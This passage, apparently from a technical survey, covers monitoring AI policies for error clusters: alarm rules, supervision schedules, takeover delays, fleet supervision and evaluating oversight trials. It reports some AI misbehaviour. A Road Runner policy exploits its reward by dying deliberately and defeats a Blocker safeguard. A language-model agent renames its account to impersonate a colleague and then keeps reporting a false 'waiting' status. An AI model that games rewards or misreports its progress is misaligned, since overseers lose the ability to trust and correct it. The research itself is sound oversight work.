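where $\bar X_t$ is the average prediction of the $m$ trees and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of their predictions. Raising an alarm when the upper end passes the threshold gives earlier warnings and more false alarms. Waiting for the lower end does the reverse. The interval describes only the spread among the trees, however, and adding more trees narrows it without adding any information about the policy. It is a useful dial for adjusting the alarm, but it doesn't measure how likely the monitor is to be wrong.

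SMARLA is also better suited to predicting how an episode will end than to tracking clusters. Once the policy has visited a group of states, that group stays on the list, so the risk estimate may remain high after the policy has recovered. A second burst of errors in the same states would add nothing to the list.

Classifiers can miss failures unlike those in their training data. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, compared several detectors using only the first quarter of each robot episode. They measured how often each detector ranked a failed episode as more likely to fail than a successful one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. For one robot policy, a classifier that read the policy's internal activations did this 77% of the time on tasks from its training data and 59% on new tasks. The ActProbe detector reached 80% and 71%. It uses the size of the planned movements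 and the mismatch between successive plans, neither of which depends directly on what the scene looks like.

The advantage did not carry over well to a real robot. Huang and colleagues tested a version of ActProbe trained in simulation on 24 recorded attempts to pick up objects. They counted a detector as correct if it raised an alarm in a failure or raised none in a success. ActProbe was correct in 11 cases, the activation classifier in 5 and a single-sample version of STAC in 1. All three did worse than the better of two trivial rules, always raising an alarm or never raising one, which would be correct in at least 12 cases.

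### Looking ahead

A simulator can show where the policy's next actions lead. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) sets out 43 safety rules for about 30 Atari games, and all the trained policies tested broke 24 of them. In Assault, for example, firing too often overheats the player's gun and costs a life. Every policy let this happen, although not firing would have prevented it.

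Their remedy uses the game emulator to look up to five steps ahead before each action. It blocks any action that would make breaking the rule unavoidable within those steps, then takes whichever remaining action the policy ranks highest. With 18 possible actions, five steps can produce $18^5$, or about 1.9 million, sequences. To save time, the program tries the policy's own choice first and searches further only if that choice leads to a violation. With this protection, neither policy in the experiment broke any rule that needed only a short look ahead.

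In Bowling, the search was too short to help. The ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after a bad throw, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps searched. Five steps pass in less than a second, so the program has to correct the action itself instead of calling a person. If every continuation within the search breaks the rule, the program lets the policy proceed as before.

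Robots in the real world have no exact emulator, so Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict how the scene would change. At each moment, their monitor generates 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, and a classifier estimates how likely they are to end in failure. They trained the classifier on the moments just before a person had stepped in, so the robot didn't have to crash to provide examples. But a person had to watch the whole first round of operation. In the final round of a coffee-pod packing task, a real robot with this monitor and human help succeeded in 92.5% of attempts, compared with 57.5% for a rival detector with a similar number of interventions. Only one person took part in each task.

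*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also estimates both the current risk and the risk that would follow from the robot's proposed action. Such predictions can give warning before an error happens, but only if the learned model is accurate in the unusual situations where failures occur.

### Scoring clusters instead of steps

Agia and colleagues count a failure as caught if an alarm sounds at any point in a failed episode. This rule is reasonable for a short task with one outcome. But a policy that runs for hours may have many error clusters, and a single alarm would then count as catching all of them.

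Scoring a detector on each step separately can also hide the clusters it misses. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 errors, in 10 long clusters of 95 and 10 short clusters of 5. A detector that needs five steps of evidence starts flagging on the sixth step of a cluster, so it flags 90 steps in each long cluster and none in the short ones. It catches 90% of the error steps but only half of the clusters.

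Per-step accuracy is even less informative. If the detector also flags 200 correct steps by mistake, it is right on 99.7% of all steps, while a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 99%.

The 200 mistaken flags could be one long false alarm or 40 short ones. The error rate per step is the same, but a supervisor would be interrupted about once every three hours in the first case and 14 times an hour in the second. To convert a rate per episode into interruptions per hour, the evaluator needs to know how long the episodes last. If 6% of successful 30-second episodes have a false alarm, that is about seven false alarms an hour.

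A better method treats each cluster as one event. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, do something similar when they combine warning signs from neighbouring video frames of a driving policy into failure windows, though their aim is to create new training scenarios. For scoring a detector, the evaluator can follow these rules:

- Join errors into one cluster if fewer than a fixed number of correct steps separate them, and join repeated alarms in the same way.
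- Count a cluster as caught only if an alarm begins within a fixed period before its first error or while intervention can still help.
- Report the lead time for each caught cluster, measured from the alarm to the last moment at which intervention helps.
- Count every alarm that matches no cluster as false, and report the number per hour of operation.

Suppose intervention in the example helps until the 30th step of a long cluster. An alarm on the sixth step gives a lead time of 24 steps, or 2.4 seconds. If intervention helps only during the first five steps, the same detector catches no clusters in time, although it still flags 90% of the errors.

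Counting clusters also gives a more realistic measure of uncertainty. Treating the 1,000 error steps as independent would give a 95% interval of about 88% to 92% for the detection rate. With 10 of 20 clusters caught, the interval is about 30% to 70%.

Liu and colleagues come closer to this approach by comparing the periods flagged by their monitor with those in which a person intervened. Their score is the number of steps in both divided by the number in either. Their monitor scored between 0.21 and 0.32, and the monitors they compared it with scored between 0.04 and 0.20. However, an alarm that ended just before the person stepped in would score zero, even if it was a useful warning. Liu and colleagues also report the average distance between alarms and interventions, which penalizes near misses less but still counts an early alarm as a mistake.

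### Waiting for more evidence

A single step often gives weak evidence of trouble. Suppose a detector's score averages 0 on ordinary steps and 1 during a cluster, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. If the alarm threshold is three standard deviations above the ordinary average, a given step in a cluster has only a 2.3% chance of exceeding it.

Suppose the detector adds up the last 16 scores. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{16}=4$, so the equivalent threshold is 12. By the end of a 16-step cluster, the sum averages 16 and has an 84% chance of exceeding the threshold, because summing increases the signal 16-fold but the noise only fourfold. A four-step cluster raises the sum by only 4, so the chance of an alarm at its end is again 2.3%. Adding up only the last four scores would raise that chance to 16%.

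STAC's running sum can also delay the alarm because it starts at the beginning of the episode. Suppose successful episodes have 20 predictions with an average distance of 1, and the threshold is 25. Trouble begins after the fifth prediction and raises the distance to 3. If the trouble continues, the alarm comes seven predictions later. If it lasts only three predictions, the sum doesn't pass 25 until the 20th prediction, 12 predictions after the trouble ended. If the policy runs much longer than the calibration episodes, the sum will eventually pass the threshold even if nothing goes wrong.

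Yahja and colleagues avoid this by letting the evidence drain away. For each temporal-difference error, they estimate the probability $p_t$ of seeing one at least as unusual in normal operation, then update a score:

$$g_t=\max\left(0,\;g_{t-1}+\ln\frac{\alpha}{p_t}\right)$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, a step with $p_t=0.005$ adds 2.3 to the score and an ordinary step with $p_t=0.5$ subtracts 2.3. If the threshold is 10, five unusual steps in a row trigger the alarm. Three unusual steps raise the score to 6.9, and three ordinary steps bring it back to zero.

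Other detectors make the same trade-off. Liu and colleagues require 5 of the last 10 states to look like failures, so a burst that produces only four such states cannot trigger the alarm. Their detector looks ten steps ahead, which offsets some of the delay. Seligmann and colleagues smooth their plan-mismatch score by giving the newest value a weight of only 10%, so when the mismatch jumps to a new level, the smoothed score takes seven predictions to move halfway there. They found this smoothing necessary because a robot sometimes changes its plan for good reasons. Their activation detector needs no smoothing, and an alarm from either detector is enough, so the combined system can respond quickly to some failures and wait for more evidence of others.

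The invented two-state chain used earlier, with clusters that average 10 steps, shows how waiting longer to sound an alarm reduces the share of errors a person can prevent. Suppose a detector flags every error and, independently, 2% of correct steps. The policy takes 10 steps per second, and the alarm sounds after a set number of flags in a row. The last column shows the share of all errors that a person could prevent by taking over instantly and staying until the cluster would have ended.

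| Flags in a row needed | False alarms per hour | Clusters missed | Errors preventable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 700 | 0% | 90% |
| 2 | about 14 | 10% | 81% |
| 3 | about 0.3 | 19% | 73% |
| 5 | about 0.0001 | 34% | 59% |

Waiting for a third flag removes almost all the false alarms but makes detection moderately worse, and waiting for a fifth adds very little benefit. In practice, false flags also tend to cluster, for instance when the lighting changes, so each additional flag required would reduce false alarms by less than the table shows. The five-flag rule misses clusters containing only 8% of the errors. This loss is small if harm grows with cluster length, but large if a single wrong action can cause a crash.

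## Setting and testing a schedule for human oversight

The simplest schedule is to watch everything, and the Atari experiments by Saunders and colleagues show what that costs. After the 4.5 hours of watching described at the start, the supervisor's decisions served as training data for a second network, the *Blocker*, which took over. The researchers estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as

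$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person spends on each frame, $\rho$ is the number of frames watched per bad action, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of bad actions the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to 4.4 hours.

Collecting examples of bad actions takes longer as the policy improves, because the supervisor waits longer for each one. After 200,000 frames, the Pong policy attempted a bad action only about once in 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples from a policy that good would take 110 days of continuous watching. In Montezuma's Revenge, a policy might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching those frames would take a year or more, and at 0.8 seconds per frame it would take two and a half years.

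### Five schedules for one policy

A supervisor who can't watch every step can check periodically. How well this works depends on how long the errors last. In the invented two-state chain, clusters of 10 errors on average alternate with about 1,000 correct steps. Suppose the supervisor checks every tenth step and takes control on seeing an error.

The calculation generously assumes that the supervisor recognises every error on sight and sees each action before it takes effect, as in the Atari experiments. It also assumes that taking over ends the errors, and that the supervisor hands control back when the cluster would have ended anyway.

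Let $q$ be the chance that an error follows an error (0.9 here), $m$ the number of steps between checks, and $d$ the *takeover delay*, which is the number of steps a person needs to notice, understand and act. The first check in a cluster is equally likely to land on any of the first $m$ steps, provided the cluster lasts that long. A cluster reaches its $j$th step with probability $q^{j-1}$, and it survives the delay with probability $q^d$. It then has as many errors still to come, on average, as a new cluster. Averaging over $j$ gives the share of errors averted:

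$$A=q^d\,\frac{1-q^m}{m(1-q)}$$

With a check every 10 steps, the supervisor averts 65% of errors if takeover is instant, 38% if it takes 5 steps and 8% if it takes 20. If errors were independent but just as common, the same checks would avert at most 10%, because seeing one error would not help predict the next.

The table compares this schedule with others for the same chain. The last row uses the detector described earlier, which flags every error and 2% of correct steps.

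| Schedule | Steps the person looks at | Instant takeover | Delay of 5 steps | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch every step | 100% | 100% | 59% | 12% |
| Check every 10th step | 10% | 65% | 38% | 8% |
| Check each step with a 10% chance | 10% | 53% | 31% | 6% |
| Watch the same 100 steps of every 1,000 | 10% | 11% | 6% | 1% |
| Wait for an alarm after three flags in a row | none before an alarm | 73% | 43% | 9% |

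Regular checks work better than random ones because random checks sometimes leave long gaps. But regular checks can fail badly if errors also recur at regular intervals. If a policy erred on every fiftieth step, checks every ten steps would land on either all of its errors or none. Checking one randomly chosen step in each block of ten avoids this problem and still averts 62% of errors when takeover is instant.

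Watching a fixed phase does poorly here because the chain has no hard phase. By contrast, the policy described earlier, which errs on 20% of steps in the first half of each episode and 1% in the second, makes 95% of its errors in the first half. The supervisor could take the controls for that half and would need no reaction time, but the policy would then do only half the work. The plain Connect Four policy would require less human work. It got the opening move wrong so often that a person could play only that move for it.

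### Reacting or predicting

Someone who watches every step still prevents only a fraction $q^d$ of the errors, or roughly $e^{-d/\ell}$ when clusters last $\ell$ steps on average. No schedule that waits for a visible error can prevent more. If the delay $d$ equals the average cluster length, the limit is about a third of the errors.

If a signal gives 30 steps of warning before half of the clusters and misses the other half, a supervisor who acts on it averts 50% of errors, whether the takeover delay is 5 steps or 20. Constant watching averts more than that with a delay of 5 steps and far less with a delay of 20. The two avert the same share when the delay is between six and seven steps. So a supervisor can wait for errors and react when clusters last much longer than the takeover delay, but when they are shorter, only prediction helps, even if it is mediocre and often raises false alarms.

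The Atari Blocker evaluated only one action at a time. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) extended it to disasters that nobody can avert at the last moment. Several networks learn from a person which states are dangerous. Before each action, a learned model of the task simulates the policy several steps ahead, and if the networks classify any predicted state as dangerous, a planner chooses a different action. In simulated control tasks, the method led to fewer disasters than a version of the earlier Blocker. But it also changed the penalties and the way the policy explored, so looking ahead may explain only part of the improvement.

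### How quickly people take over and how long they stay alert

Most measurements of takeover delay come from driving. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reports study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by car manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

For a policy that acts ten times a second, a delay of 2.72 seconds lasts 27 steps. A person watching constantly would then avert about 6% of the errors in the invented chain, and shortening the delay to 1.14 seconds would raise that to only about 31%. To avert half the errors with a delay of 2.72 seconds, the clusters would have to last nearly four seconds on average. A policy that makes one decision every few seconds is much easier to supervise this way. If the task can pause while the person thinks, as a board game can, the policy takes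 no steps during the delay.

Averages also hide slow responses. *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* reports an experiment in which drivers took 3.98 seconds on average to first touch the controls, with individual times from 1.10 to 16.30 seconds. A driver who has touched the wheel may not yet understand the situation. Because response times vary this much, a trial should draw delays from the whole measured range instead of using the average every time.

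Warnings in real cars can come far too late for any of these drivers. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests of two cars that issued takeover requests 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane. A driver with the average reaction time would have responded more than two seconds after the car crossed the line. Longer warnings seem to lead to more takeovers and better ones. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds of warning but most safely with 7.

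The supervisor's attention is also limited, which weakens the case for constant watching. According to *Underload on the Road*, when people monitor for rare events, most of the decline in their performance happens within the first 15 minutes, and a decline is more likely when the task demands little. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a 15% fall in detection over 30 minutes of monotonous work. If the supervisor who checks every tenth step overlooks 15% of the errors in front of them, the share of errors averted with instant takeover falls from 65% to 58%.

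As a policy improves, supervising it becomes harder. People miss rare targets more often than common ones and respond to them more slowly, as *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* explains. They also come to trust a system that almost never fails, which *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes among operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours. When something goes wrong, passive supervisors may struggle to work out the cause and choose a remedy, a problem that *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* calls being out of the loop.

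Short watches with breaks are a sensible response. An evaluator can also insert known errors into a simulated or recorded session and count how many the supervisor catches. This measures the real detection rate, which the calculations above assume is 100%.

### Handing control back

In the worked example, the supervisor hands back control at exactly the right moment. In practice, the supervisor can keep control while the policy continues to propose actions, and wait until more than one proposal looks right before handing it back.

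The hidden Markov model described earlier can be used to estimate how long to wait before returning control to the policy. In that example, the policy errs on 70% of troubled steps and 0.1% of calm ones, and trouble has a 10% chance of ending at each step. After one correct proposal, the chance that the policy is still in trouble is 73%. It falls to 13% after three consecutive correct proposals and to 1% after five. Waiting for five instead of three lowers the number of errors expected during the rest of the troubled period from about 0.8 to 0.07, but requires two more steps of human control.

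This reasoning applies when the errors come from a disturbance that ends by itself, such as a frozen sensor. If the cause is a hard region, the supervisor should keep control until the system has left it, even if the policy's proposals look good. If the policy has drifted into unfamiliar states, the supervisor has to steer the system back to familiar ones before returning control, since waiting alone won't help.

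*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) is a similarly cautious method for robots that learn from human corrections. The robot calls for help when its estimated risk of failure is in the highest 1% so far, or when the state is unusually unfamiliar. It takes control back only when the risk is below the median and its own proposed action is close to the human's. The wide gap between the two risk thresholds stops control from switching repeatedly between the robot and the human.

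Each switch has a cost, which Hoque and colleagues express as

$$B=C\,(L+I)$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers in an episode, $L$ is the number of steps lost in switching to the human and back, and $I$ is the number of actions the human takes per takeover. In a simulated task that involved placing a ring over a peg, ThriftyDAgger asked for 1.35 takeovers and 21.3 human actions per successful episode. An older method, SafeDAgger, asked for 4.00 takeovers and 19.5 actions. If switching were free, SafeDAgger would be slightly cheaper. If each takeover costs 10 steps of switching, the burdens are about 35 steps for ThriftyDAgger and 60 for SafeDAgger.

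### Spending a fixed amount of help

Supervisors with a fixed oversight budget have to decide which moments deserve it. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied this with a trained program that taught another program to play Pac-Man. The teacher could give advice 1,000 times, which is about half the number of steps in one good game. They compared four rules:

- Give all the advice at the start.
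- Save it for states where the teacher's action values differ widely.
- Save it for such states, and give it only if the student announces a wrong action.
- Do the same, but predict the student's action instead of asking for it.

Correcting the student when it announced a wrong action generally worked best. Saving advice for important states usually worked slightly better than giving it all at the start. Predicting the student's intended action worked well when the predictions were right about 80% of the time or more, but at 61% accuracy it did slightly worse than ignoring the student's intentions. The supervisor should therefore see the policy's next action in advance where possible. However, Torrey and Taylor measured how fast the student learned, and the best moments for teaching may not be the best ones for preventing damage.

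Their teacher also watched every step to decide when to give advice. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* treats that attention as effort to be limited. The student asks for the teacher's attention when its own action values differ widely, and the teacher then decides whether to advise. The teacher keeps watching until the student no longer needs advice. This reduced the number of states the teacher watched from 72,382 to 64,711 with about the same learning. The reduction grew to about 92,000 states when the student had trained for longer beforehand, presumably because it had become better at recognizing which states mattered.

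Students that asked in important states learned faster than those that asked at random half the time. Asking when the student was uncertain, or when the state was unfamiliar, did worse than asking at random, because a few moments decide a game of Pac-Man and those rules rarely picked out the important states. The same researchers expect uncertainty and unfamiliarity to be more useful in tasks where most mistakes are reversible.

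A budget can also set the alarm threshold directly. With a budget of 1%, ThriftyDAgger puts its thresholds at the 99th percentiles of risk and unfamiliarity. In the ring task, the unfamiliarity alarm fired on 1.15% of steps and the risk alarm on 0.79%, so together they used almost twice the budget. Anyone who combines several alarms has to divide the budget among them.

### One supervisor for several agents

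Sharing a supervisor makes sense when each agent needs help only occasionally, but two agents may need it at once. Suppose each agent runs for 1,000 steps on average between clusters, and each takeover occupies the supervisor for 30 steps. Clusters are too short to wait in a queue, so a cluster that begins while the supervisor is busy goes unattended. With $N$ agents, the chance of this is

$$\frac{0.03\,(N-1)}{1+0.03\,(N-1)}$$

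That gives 6% for three agents, 21% for ten and 47% for thirty. When two supervisors pool twenty agents, both are busy for about 9% of new clusters, compared with 21% when each supervises ten alone.

The formula assumes that agents get into trouble independently, but agents that run the same policy share its weaknesses. If the light changes across a warehouse, ten robots may start to fail in the same second, and one supervisor can help only one of them at a time. An evaluator should look for error clusters that occur in several agents at once before deciding how many agents to assign to each supervisor.

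The ThriftyDAgger paper reports a study in which 10 people each supervised three simulated robots. With three of the four methods tested, participants played a memory game until a robot requested help. With the fourth, they watched all three robots constantly and stepped in when they chose.

| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant watching | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 |
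| SafeDAgger alarms | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 |
| LazyDAgger alarms | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger alarms | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 |

Good alarms worked better than constant watching, even though the participants had another task to do. Bad alarms worked worse than no alarms, and SafeDAgger's frequent interruptions also frustrated people. The study was small, and each session lasted only 350 steps, which is too short to learn much about fatigue.

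Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, simulated a much larger fleet, with 100 robots and 10 supervisors. Their rule sends help first to robots that are stuck, then to those whose policy is uncertain, and then to those at risk of getting stuck. A supervisor who takes control keeps it for at least five steps. They judged each rule by its *return on human effort*, the fleet's total reward divided by the human time spent, adjusted for the numbers of robots and people. Their rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives.

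Helping stuck robots first didn't always improve results. In a task where a robotic hand turned a cube, the robots were so unreliable that they were likely to drop it again after a reset. The simulations also used trained programs as supervisors, with a perfect understanding of each situation and no delay in switching between robots, so the gains may be smaller with people. In a test with four real robot arms and two people, the new rule did only slightly better. One reason was that the policy could be uncertain because several actions were equally good, and then it needed no help.

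### Errors that no signal flags

A supervisor who checks only the steps that trigger an alarm won't find the errors that the alarms miss. Saunders and colleagues argue that a program that decides when to call a person must never overlook a new kind of disaster. None of the detectors discussed earlier comes close to that standard, so the supervisor should keep part of the budget for random checks of unflagged steps.

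These checks also help measure what share of errors the alarms catch. Suppose a supervisor averts 800 errors after alarms during a period with 100,000 unflagged steps, and 2,000 widely spaced random checks of those steps find four more errors. That suggests the alarms missed about 200 errors and caught about 80% of the total. With only four errors found, the true share could be from about 61% to 94%. Without the random checks, the supervisor's records would contain only the errors that the alarms had caught.

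A supervisor also has to check the right thing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for information. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Each report looks reasonable on its own, so a supervisor who read only the latest message could have checked dozens of times without noticing a problem. Checking the account list or the recipient once would have exposed the error.

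The same study examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents work together. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of all runs, but no response removed the faulty belief or the damage. A language model did the annotation, so the exact percentages depend on its judgement. Even so, they suggest that more reviewers won't help much if each one reads the same plausible summary. A random check should compare the agent's account with the actual state of the task, such as whether the file exists or the gripper holds the cup.

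### Trying out a schedule

An evaluator can make a first estimate of a schedule's benefit from recorded episodes by marking the steps a person would have watched under the schedule, adding the takeover delay and counting the errors that would have fallen under human control. But a real takeover changes what happens next, so a recording can't show whether it would have prevented the errors or only shifted them to other steps. A simulator trial can test this by using a stronger policy in place of the person, with realistic delays and occasional lapses. The policy under supervision should not learn during the trial. In both DAgger studies, human corrections also served as training data, so part of the benefit came from better policies rather than well-timed takeovers.

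The most useful result is a plot of errors averted against steps watched, with one point for each threshold or checking interval. Steps watched should include those spent on false alarms, switching and waiting before handback. For the invented chain with instant takeover, checking 2% of steps averts 20% of errors, 4% averts 37%, 10% averts 65% and 20% averts 82%. The curve flattens because more of the additional checks fall in clusters that the supervisor would have caught anyway.

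Each point needs a comparison with random checks that use the same amount of human time and the same takeover and handback rules. In the chain, random checks of 10% of steps avert 53% of errors, so a detector that averted 50% for the same effort would be worse than random checking. Hoque and colleagues made this kind of comparison in the fleet study by matching the average human time of a random rule to that of the rule they proposed.

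To measure the uncertainty, the evaluator resamples whole episodes. They draw 200 episodes with replacement from the 200 test episodes, recalculate the difference between the two schedules, and repeat this several thousand times. They then report the interval containing the middle 95% of the results. Resampling single steps would treat ten errors from one cluster as ten separate pieces of evidence. If episodes from the same day share the same weather or faulty camera, the evaluator should resample whole days.

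Running both schedules from the same starting states, with the same random numbers, makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the better schedule averts 0.5 more errors per episode, and this difference has a standard deviation of 3. Detecting it with 80% probability at the 5% level takes about

$$\left(\frac{2.8\times 3}{0.5}\right)^2\approx 280$$

episodes. These should be different episodes from the ones used to choose the thresholds, or the schedule will look better than it is.

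If no serious error gets through in $n$ independent trial episodes, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit of about $3/n$ on the true share of episodes with such an error, at 95% confidence, because $(1-3/n)^n$ is about 0.05. After 300 clean episodes, the limit is about 1%.

The rule gives a valid limit on errors per step only if the steps are independent. With 1,000 steps per episode, 300 clean episodes would then give a limit of one error per 100,000 steps. But if errors cluster, the same 300 episodes are consistent with 1% of episodes being bad ones in which the policy errs on a fifth of the steps. The overall error rate would then be 0.2% of steps, 200 times that limit.

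### Intervening without knowing the outcome

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) ran a trial with many of these features. Language-model agents did back-office work for a simulated online shop, and other language models supervised them. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it, but could intervene only once per run. Of the 87 runs, 62 were on course to fail and 25 to succeed, and the supervisors didn't know which were which.

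Canale and Soulis scored interventions using branched simulation, running five continuations from the new action and five from the agent's original one. The score is the difference in success rates, minus 5 percentage points for the interruption. The continuations from the original action matter because agents often recover without help. When they restarted failed runs at a random step without correcting anything, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time.

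The best supervisor gained 29.1 points per run after deducting a penalty for interruptions, with a 95% interval of 21 to 38. All five supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run, so they differed mainly in where they intervened and what they did. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it saw the whole failed run afterwards, but by only 30.6 points when it had to act live. It tended to intervene early, usually by making the agent read a document or an order. The agent could still make the same mistake after the supervisor had used its only intervention.

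A supervisor who explains past failures well may still be poor at preventing new ones, so a trial has to test people or models in the live role. For the other three models tested both ways, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

The trial also had far more failures than most deployments would. The best supervisor intervened needlessly in 2 of the 25 successful runs. If 1% of runs were heading for failure, its rescues would add about 0.46 points per run on average, while its needless interruptions would subtract about 0.44. A supervisor that looks clearly worthwhile in a test full of failures might therefore have almost no net benefit in normal use. Evaluators should recalculate the result with the failure rate they expect in deployment.

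### Repeating the trial after retraining

Further training can make a working safeguard fail. The first Blocker for the Atari game Road Runner worked well early in training. After 16 million frames, the policy learned to earn more points by waiting in the top right corner for its pursuer to kill it, which let it replay an easy level. The Blocker's training data contained few examples of this behavior, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised policy.

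Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels and retrained it, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. They could make this repair only because they were still counting deaths long after the person had stopped watching.

Continued training can also bring back an error that the policy had apparently unlearned. After one policy had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a forbidden action still swung between one in a billion and 30%. It stopped attempting the action completely only when the researchers froze the network and had it always choose its most probable action. A schedule tested on one saved version of a policy therefore applies only to that version. If training continues during use, the evaluator should keep running the random checks and repeat the full trial whenever they find more errors than before, and after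 any planned update or change of sensor.
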